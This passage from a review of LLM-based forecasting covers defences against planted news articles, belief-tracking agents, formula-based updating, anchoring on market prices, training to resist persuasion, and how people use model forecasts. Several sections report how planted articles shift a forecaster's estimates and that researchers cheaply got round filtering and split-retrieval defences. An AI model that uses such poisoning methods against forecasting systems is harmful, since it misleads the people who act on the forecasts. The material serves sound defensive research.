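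Instructions have had mixed results in other tasks. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a small Llama model gave up 97% of its right answers to exam questions under misleading persuasion. Telling it to consider the evidence carefully and avoid being swayed by incorrect information lowered that rate only to 95%, though on safety questions the rate fell from 94% to 81%. Huang and colleagues found that instructions to resist persuasion worked better than extra training for two of their models. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling a model to be rational hardly changed its tendency to extend recent trends in share returns.

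### Limiting the influence of any one article

Lu and Zhang also had the forecaster make a separate estimate from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. Each article then affects only one estimate, however convincing it is. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, but the method required an extra forecast for every article. One planted article per question raised the average estimate by 3 points instead of 13.

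Five planted articles still raised the median by 13 points because they supplied about five of the seven estimates. If five of seven articles honestly reprint one mistaken agency report, the median will also reflect the mistake, so the program needs to group copies before it takes the median.

The median also fails to combine independent evidence. In the earlier example, five reports of unrelated signs together justified an estimate of 83%, but each one alone justified only 31%, so the median would be 31%. The method works best when most of the articles are reliable and report much the same evidence.

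Another option is to accept news only from known publishers. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, planted articles from obscure websites had no measurable effect, and accuracy on ordinary news did not fall. But a list like this can exclude a small local newspaper with better information, and the program has to verify who published each article.

Zhang and Stadie tested two stronger defences. In passage filtering, a second model removes passages that it classifies as fabricated. In split retrieval, separate runs search separate parts of the news archive, and the program reports the median forecast. Each defence worked against a single invented article. The researchers in both studies found inexpensive ways round every defence they tested on its own, and the combination of filtering and split retrieval also failed when there were enough planted articles.

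The combination has significant drawbacks even when nobody is planting articles. It changed 29% of the forecaster's ordinary decisions, discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved, and used 48 model calls instead of one. Some of those decisions would have changed in any repeat run, and a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one. But the forecaster also declined to decide more often, and 39% is a lot of genuine news to lose on a day without false reports. Split retrieval also requires control of the search index, which systems that search the open web don't have.

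### Keeping a running estimate

A model can also lose track of what it has learned as search results pile up in its prompt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) addresses this with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system in which the model keeps a short record of its estimate and the reasons for it.

The model starts with the question and the market price, if there is one. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, and the program carries it out. After reading the results, the model rewrites its record, which contains its current estimate, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It also chooses the next action, using the open questions to help write the next search. The program adds each new record and set of results to the prompt. This continues until the model submits a forecast, for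 up to ten steps. The program runs the whole process five times and averages the final estimates. Despite the system's name, the model revises its estimate by judgement, not by Bayes' rule.

One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the estimate fell from 50% to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% once the model had evidence that President Trump had signed an order changing the name and that Google Maps had adopted it. At the last step, the model lowered its estimate to 28% without a new search, reasoning that someone would have to edit the site's map images by hand. The site did not make the change in time. The five runs averaged 57%, so the other runs mostly failed to account for the manual editing.

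The jump from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, which is high for evidence like a name change on another company's maps. Keeping a record shows a tester which search caused each revision, but it doesn't ensure that the revisions are the right size.

Murphy measured the benefit of the record by running the same search loop without it on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. The scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50. The record raised the score by 3.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.42, which could be chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reported that all three parts of the system (the record, the averaging and a final statistical correction) improved forecasts across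 five models. In the revised version, the correction brought no clear overall gain for Gemini Pro.

Almost all of the improvement came from questions with a market price. On these questions, Gemini Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it, while repeating the price it had seen would have scored 81.5. The record also reduced the typical spread between its five runs from 9 points to 3. Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the model close to the price, which would reduce overreaction to weak news but might also reduce its response to strong news.

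Murphy also tried deleting the older search results, so that the model saw only its latest record and the latest results. On the 92 questions with complete results, the score rose by 2.4, though the 95% interval just included zero. If the model doesn't need the older text, a vivid article need not stay in the prompt for the rest of the run. Murphy did not test whether the model leaves vivid language out of its record.

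### Combining likelihoods by formula

Some systems ask the model only how strongly each item supports each answer, then use a formula to calculate the final estimate. This prevents the model from counting the same evidence twice and shows how much each item contributed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *LEAP*.

LEAP takes its starting estimate from past data where possible and otherwise from a model call with no news. The model then reads each news item in a separate call, without seeing the others. It chooses a verbal label for how strongly the item supports each possible answer and names the item's original source. The program keeps one item from each source, converts the labels into likelihoods and combines them with the starting estimate using Bayes' rule. It can also repeat each reading and give the item less weight when the readings disagree. A user can find out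 what one item contributed by deleting it and running the formula again.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that contained the same evidence. LEAP was right more often with all five models they tested, and its Brier score was better with three and about the same with the other two. The table shows results from a smaller set of tasks. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and they determine the cost.

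| Method | Brier score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 5,733 |
| One prompt, also given LEAP's starting estimate | 0.251 | 6,521 |
| LEAP without repeated readings | 0.222 | 5,869 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 11,508 |

LEAP without repeated readings achieved three-quarters of the improvement for about 2% more tokens. The starting estimate was essential, since removing it worsened the full system's score to 0.281. Without grouping by source, the score was 0.230 and the forecasts became overconfident, as one would expect if the system counted copies as separate evidence. The tasks included looking up facts as well as forecasting, so the gains on news questions alone could differ.

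The disadvantage of reading each item separately is that the model can miss conclusions that depend on more than one item. If one article gives the length of a company's audit and another gives its starting date, a model that never sees the two together will miss that the audit ends too late for a filing.

Murphy tested a similar idea and got worse results. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it rated how typical they would be if it were not. The program used the two ratings to estimate a likelihood ratio:

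ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)

Successive searches often find the same information, so the program weakened each ratio by raising it to a power before multiplying the odds. Murphy chose the power that worked best on the 80 questions used to score it, 0.35, which favoured the formula. The formula scored 65.7, better than the starting estimates (63.1) but worse than the running estimate, which scored 70.4 with the same search results.

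The weakening may have been part of the problem. The largest possible ratio is 10.5/0.5, or 21, and raising it to the power of 0.35 reduces it to 2.9, so even an official announcement could raise an estimate of 20% only to 42%. Murphy's model also had to rate a whole batch of search results at once, whereas LEAP's model reads one item at a time. LEAP's baseline was also easier to beat, because it was a single prompt rather than a model that revised its estimate after every search.

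Neither study checked whether persuasive wording changes the likelihoods. If a model gives a vivid article a stronger label than a dry one with the same facts, the formula will carry the error into the estimate, but a tester could detect it by comparing the two labels.

### Starting from the market price

A market price gives the model a starting estimate that already reflects most public news. *Forecasting Future Language* tested several ways of using the price with GPT-5.1 on 856 markets about which words companies would say on earnings calls.

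| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| Same, with the market price added to the prompt | 0.167 |
| Same, and told to treat the price as a starting point and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 |

Telling the model what to do with the price clearly helped, but its revisions still made the forecast worse than the price alone. The blend beat the price by only 0.001. The model was most useful when the market was undecided. When the price was between 50% and 60% and the model's forecast was below 50%, the model was closer to the outcome in 17 of 30 cases. When it contradicted a price above 70%, it was closer in only one of 14.

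The blend shrinks every departure from the market price to 30% of its size. It cuts a ten-point shift caused by empty wording to three points, but it also cuts a justified 23-point revision to about seven. Blending makes sense when traders have already read the same news. If the model has found something they missed, the blend removes most of a useful revision. Most questions also have no market, and where there is one, any bias in its prices carries over into the forecast.

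### Rewriting the news in neutral language

If tone sways a forecaster, one remedy is to have another model first rewrite each article in neutral language. There appears to be no published test of whether this improves forecasts or reduces the effect of wording. Researchers have studied neutral rewriting mainly as a task in itself. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), for example, changes how a news story is presented while keeping its facts, then measures how well a model can restore the original.

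Murphy ran the closest test in a forecasting system. Before the forecaster estimated likelihoods, another model condensed each batch of search results from about 7,600 characters to 800, keeping what mattered for the question. The Brier Index rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on what else the forecaster could see. Murphy was trying to shorten the text rather than neutralise it, so the gain may have nothing to do with tone.

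Summaries don't remove false claims. Lu and Zhang's forecaster reduced every article to bullet points, and the planted articles still moved its forecasts by more than 20 points. Neutral rewriting could also delete evidence, such as an official's change in wording from "under review" to "in the final stage of review".

The four-version test could measure both the benefit and the damage of rewriting articles, using one extra model call per article. In the invented example, a perfect rewriter would reduce the effect of wording from 7 points to zero and leave the effect of the facts at 17. If the effect of the facts fell too, the rewriter would be removing evidence.

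### Training models to revise correctly

Training can address overreaction if someone can calculate the correct forecasts. Gao and colleagues did this with computer-generated series of numbers that followed known rules. The model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was given 40 past values and forecast the next one or two. It overreacted on all six kinds of series. Regressing its errors on its revisions gave slopes between −0.456 and −0.260, so outcomes moved, on average, only 54% to 74% as far as the model's revisions.

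The researchers then trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. On new series, the slopes were between −0.073 and −0.027 and no longer statistically significant. The training cost a few hundred dollars. A separate version, trained on real share returns, also stopped forecasting that recent gains would continue. But the prompts contained only numbers, so the results don't show whether such training would make a model less sensitive to tone.

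Nobody can calculate how much most news should change an estimate, so a developer would probably train a model on outcomes. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the right answers is not the best method. In the experiment, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer, saw which one the customer preferred, and tried again with new flights. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the customer's choices picked the right flight 81% of the time. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, did so 37% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing and no better than in its first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models not trained for the task often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the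 cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma on the right answers and another on the Bayesian program's guesses, including its mistakes. The copy trained on the guesses reached 76%, compared with 61% for the other. In the first round, even a perfect reasoner can't know what the customer wants, so a model trained on right answers learns to be more confident than the evidence allows. The copy trained on guesses also did better on tasks it had not trained on, with 66% against 53% for hotels and 73% against 61% for online shopping.

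*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the two kinds of training more closely. The model trained on the guesses made the same choice as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Changing the order of the evidence didn't significantly change either model's agreement with the program. The researchers could also recover the correct probabilities more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on guesses, so the training seems to have changed more than that model's final answers.

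The evidence in this task was a customer's choice of flight, which has no tone or publisher. To adapt the method to news, a developer could invent cases with known rates, like the example of the newspaper and the banks, and write each one in both plain and persuasive language. The correct answer would be the same for both versions, so the model would learn to ignore the difference in wording. It is unknown whether this would carry over to real news.

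### Training models to resist persuasion

Developers can also train a model on conversations in which someone tries to talk it out of a right answer, but the model may learn to reject good arguments too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reported this problem and proposed training on a mixture of good and bad persuasion.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* compared the two approaches on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model accepted valid corrections to its wrong answers and how often misleading arguments made it give up right ones.

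| Training | Exam questions: accepted corrections | Exam questions: gave up right answers | Safety questions: accepted corrections | Safety questions: gave up right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Resistance only | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixture | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

The model trained only to resist hardly changed its answers for any reason. A forecaster like that would do well in a test with planted articles, but its estimate would hardly move when a company announced its listing. The mixture worked well on safety questions, where the model still accepted most corrections and became much harder to mislead. On exam questions, which are closer to forecasting because they depend on facts, misleading arguments still succeeded three-quarters of the time.

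Results also vary between models. After Huang and colleagues trained several models to recognise and resist persuasive tactics, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, while the Llama models resisted less than 14% of the time. These figures cover only misleading persuasion, so GPT-4o-mini may have become resistant to sound arguments too.

A single overall score can hide this trade-off. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested training methods on 800 clinical questions and combined resistance to pressure and acceptance of valid corrections into one score. The method with the highest score, 90%, accepted only 60% of the corrections, while another accepted 98% but scored 36%. If the score counts every question equally, at most a quarter of the questions used to score the top method can have tested corrections, so the score mostly measured resistance to pressure. News forecasters read far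 more genuine reports than false ones, so a developer who chose a training method by such a score could easily pick one that makes the forecasts worse.

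## Using model forecasts in decisions

The remedies reduce a model's errors but do not eliminate them, so anyone who acts on its forecasts needs to know which errors would be expensive. Suppose a supplier will lose a contract worth 1,000,000 if the company files for its listing this quarter. The supplier can protect itself now for 400,000. Protection saves, on average, 1,000,000 times the probability of a filing, so it is worth buying only if that probability is above 40%.

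After the newspaper's report about the banks, the correct estimate is a 31% chance that the company will file. The supplier should not buy protection at that probability, because protection would save 313,000 on average, which is 87,000 less than it costs. A model that counts five copies of the report as independent evidence gives 83%, and a supplier that acts on this estimate will buy protection. The supplier may never discover the mistake, because the purchase will look wise if the company files.

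If protection cost only 100,000, the threshold would be 10% and the supplier should buy at either 31% or 83%, so the same error would cost nothing. An error costs money only when the threshold lies between the correct estimate and the mistaken one. The cost is then the potential loss multiplied by the difference between the correct estimate and the threshold. An estimate of 41% would therefore have wasted the same 87,000 as one of 83%. Someone who wanted the supplier to buy would have to raise the estimate by only ten points, and persuasive wording raised it by as much as nine in the invented four-version test.

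The Brier score reflects the harm from forecast errors better across many users than for a single user. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an error of size d costs them an average of d²/2 times the potential loss, which is 5,000 for a ten-point error and about 135,000 for a 52-point error. The supplier has only one threshold, so a ten-point error costs it either nothing or up to 100,000.

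It therefore helps to calculate the threshold before looking at the forecast. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, the user can skip checking the news.

### How people use a model's forecast

In an early trial, even an assistant designed to give bad forecasts seemed to help people. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

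Both GPT-4 assistants reduced people's errors by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.39). Yet when the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the other by 20%. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, the gap between the error reductions widened, with one at 41% and the other at 29% (p = 0.024), but they chose that comparison after seeing the data.

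*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the trial does not isolate the reason for the gain. People may have recognised the biased assistant's wildest figures and ignored them. Or the control group's guesses may have been just as wild, in which case almost any starting point would have helped. The trial also doesn't show how unaided people would have done, and GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the news.

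How people consult a model may matter a great deal. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams forecast live Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without. Ming then sorted the people who had a model by how they used it.

| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 35 people without a model | 0.147 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 0.104 |
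| 9 people who used the model to check their own guess | 0.317 |
| 9 people who reasoned back and forth with the model | 0.038 |
| The models alone, on average | 0.055 |
| The market | 0.035 |

The people who asked a model to check their guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. This is worrying for anyone who treats a quick human check as a safeguard, but the study was a pilot. The groups were small, and each may have contained only a few teams whose members made the same mistakes. The people who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, although their average score was slightly worse than the market's.

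Averaging human and model judgements may add nothing. In a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's did no better than the model's alone. The people and models worked separately, so the result does not rule out a benefit from working together.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining those forecasts with the forecasts of four language models improved the score by 3.35%. A weaker forecaster can help if its forecasts tend to differ from the stronger ones in the direction of the actual outcome.

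The gain depended on the outside forecast. It was close to zero on Polymarket and larger on Manifold, a smaller forecasting market. In the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, the models received a combined weight of 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market gives 70% and all four models give 55%, a weight of 0.20 lowers the estimate to 67%, while a weight of 0.03 hardly changes it. These were open models without access to news, and a separate test on later questions was inconclusive. According to the study, better Brier scores also do not establish better decisions, which is consistent with what the supplier's example suggests.

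### Persuasion by the model's explanation

Rhetoric in a news article can sway a model's forecast, and rhetoric in the model's explanation can then sway the person using the forecast to make a decision. The explanation may also hide the article's influence from that person. If an article's alarming tone led the model to raise its estimate, the model could still list the article's facts as its reasons, in calm prose.

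These explanations can be very dense. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a 7% chance, four detailed reasons and 212 sources. Few users would check even a tenth of those sources.

Dense information also seems to persuade people. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues had language models discuss British political issues with adults in the UK. Emphasising facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy they tested. Across all the conversations, the amount of information predicted how far people's views moved.

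Stafford finds this reassuring because it suggests that models persuade people in the ordinary way, by giving reasons, and have no special power over them. Instructing the models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that keep giving them false information.

In the same experiment, the more advanced and persuasive models were also less accurate. Inaccuracy had no correlation with persuasive effect, so there was no sign that false information made the models more or less persuasive. People may have responded to how much evidence there seemed to be, without being able to tell whether it was true.

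The second reading seems more important for forecasts. Users need time to discover that a model is inaccurate and stop trusting it, since an event that doesn't happen after the model gave it 83% proves very little. There are also commercial and political reasons to make explanations persuasive. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* argues that public forecasts will have an impact only if their reasoning can change the minds of people with a lot staked on a position. Reasoning that persuasive would work just as well in support of a wrong forecast.

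Experiments on other tasks suggest that explanations make people follow a model more often, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

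People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03), but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase reliance the most. People may have become suspicious of them, in which case a calm explanation like the one from FutureSearch would be harder to resist than one that is obviously trying to persuade.

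*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%), but no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The two studies are compatible, since following a model more often improves decisions when the model is usually right, but doesn't protect people when an article has misled the model.

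Even the people who build forecasting bots have trouble spotting an estimate with a poor basis. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in recent tournaments. One described a bug that put the wrong text into the prompt. The model still produced answers, and none looked obviously broken. Another builder's bot had given too much weight to biased sources, and a third had relied on a misreading of a foreign-language website.

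Some of the builders mainly review forecasts that look strange or differ sharply from the crowd's. This saves time, because a single forecast can generate ten megabytes of logs, but it can miss costly errors. If the crowd gave the filing a 38% chance and the model gave it 41%, nobody would check the forecast, yet the three-point difference would lead the supplier to buy protection.

### Checks for a user

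A user who can't change the forecasting system can still test a particular estimate. The table lists five checks, the fault each could reveal and the evidence for it. None of the studies cited here tested whether the checks lead ordinary users to better decisions.

| Check | Fault it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Get an estimate before and after each news item | Revisions that are too large or that follow the wording | Researchers use it to study models; untested as an aid to users |
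| Run the forecast again without the most influential article | Reliance on one false report | Researchers have compared forecasts with and without planted articles; untested as an aid to users |
| Trace each report to its origin | Copies counted as separate evidence | Automatic grouping by source improved forecasts in LEAP; tracing by users is untested |
| Compare the estimate with a market or crowd | Errors that other forecasters have not made | Combining forecasts can improve accuracy; the effect on decisions is untested |
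| Record the estimate, the reasons and the outcome | Steering that average accuracy hides | Researchers have found steering this way; untested as a routine for users |

The first check would expose the flaw in the model that misled the supplier. As the model read the five copies one by one, its estimate would rise from 20% to 31%, 45%, 60%, 73% and 83%, when it should have stayed at 31% after the first. For a single news item, the user can calculate the likelihood ratio that the revision implies and judge whether the item justifies it. Each estimate should be the average of several runs to reduce noise.

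The second check can fail if the user skips the third. Removing one of the five copies would lower the estimate only from 83% to 73%, so the supplier would conclude that no single article mattered. If the supplier first traced all five to the same agency and removed the whole story, the estimate would fall to 20%. A large drop identifies which story to verify before spending 400,000, but it does not prove that the story is false, since removing a genuine announcement would have the same effect.

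A user can trace a report by looking for the same quotations, figures or unnamed official in several articles, then finding the earliest article. A missing agency credit doesn't show that a report is independent.

Comparing the model's estimate with a market price works best if the model has not seen the price, since it may otherwise have copied it. When the two disagree, the user should look for specific information that the model had and the traders lacked. Dominus found no forecaster on ForecastBench that demonstrably beat the market price, so a disagreement with a busy market is more often a reason to investigate than an opportunity. Agreement does not prove the estimate is right, because the traders may have relied on the same false report as the model.

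A second language model is a weaker comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. On average, all three gave probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high. The correlation overstates how much the models share faults, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, two models that have read the same misleading article may well agree. When Alexander wanted to check the 7% estimate, a second AI system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The human's answer was probably the more useful confirmation.

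That advantage could disappear if human forecasters start relying on the same models. Spiro found no clear sign that this had happened on Metaculus, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

The last check is to write down, before the outcome is known, the estimate, the threshold and the article that mattered most. Later, the user can separate the cases in which that article pointed toward the actual outcome from those in which it did not, as Zhang and Stadie did with their invented articles. Someone who makes only a few such decisions a year won't have enough cases for statistics, but can still reread their reasons and judge whether they were sound.

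Users' own records are also more trustworthy than tests on past events. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT for live forecasts of US inflation, which were largely inaccurate and out of date. But its "forecasts" of past inflation were comparable to those from standard methods.

### The debate over relying on AI forecasts

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the accuracy of AI on ordinary forecasting questions largely settled. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions. An AI forecaster can answer almost any question within minutes, so Alexander thinks researchers should now study how its accuracy changes on less ordinary questions.

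Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is more cautious. On ForecastBench's index, the best AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Harford calls that score much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience. So even a system that matches the best human forecasters leaves users with a lot of uncertainty.

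Harford also argues that forecasting is valuable for the thinking it requires, much as writing an essay is. Experts and decision-makers who work through possible futures together may learn something they wouldn't learn from being given a probability. For example, the supplier's managers might discover that they could renegotiate the contract. Getting a model to encourage such thinking may be difficult. Ming gave 30 people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. About 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of people given an ordinary one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Users rated the experience very poorly.

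A forecaster with good average accuracy may also be the wrong one for a particular decision. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* points out that a forecaster's average record means little to someone making one high-stakes choice. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly short-term, although the company has a stake in the comparison. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes on simulated problems with explosive growth and a risk of sudden change. Such growth is common in finance and epidemics, where people often need to decide whether to buy protection.

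Decision-makers also tend to ask what they should do rather than what will happen. The supplier's purchase doesn't affect the filing, so an ordinary forecast is enough. A government deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic needs conditional forecasts, one for each choice. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new test.

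Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one condition comes true. If the government closes the schools, nobody will learn whether the forecast for keeping them open was right. A forecast can also change its own outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads policymakers to act, which prevents many of the cases. The forecast would then look wrong even if it had correctly predicted what would happen without action. Persuasive explanations are especially risky in such situations because the outcome may never show that the forecast was wrong.

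Users can at least check whether a model's conditional forecasts are consistent. Before the newspaper's report, the company had a 28% chance of having hired banks. The chance of a filing was 43% if it had hired them and 11% if it had not, so the overall chance had to be 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%. If a model accepted the 28% and 11% figures but gave 60% instead of 43%, the overall chance would have to be 25%, and an estimate of 20% would be inconsistent. Users can run such tests before the outcome is known, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did with forecasts of share returns several years ahead, but forecasts that pass can still be wrong.

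Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what effect a decision would have. If suppliers buy protection when they hear rumours of a filing, filings will be more common among companies whose suppliers are protected, though the protection doesn't cause them. In Alexander's example, voters elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win would be correct, but it would not show that their policies harm the economy.

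Alexander suggests asking a model for many conditional forecasts that also specify factors such as the earlier state of the economy, then comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for a model. At least one company is trying something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

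The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure causal forecasting with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to compare the outcomes of both choices. The results may not carry over to real politics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used real research, scoring AI forecasts of 3,068 effects against the results of 39 papers. Vivalt concludes that such forecasts can help policymakers initially estimate an intervention's effect, which is useful because they often have to decide without a randomised trial.
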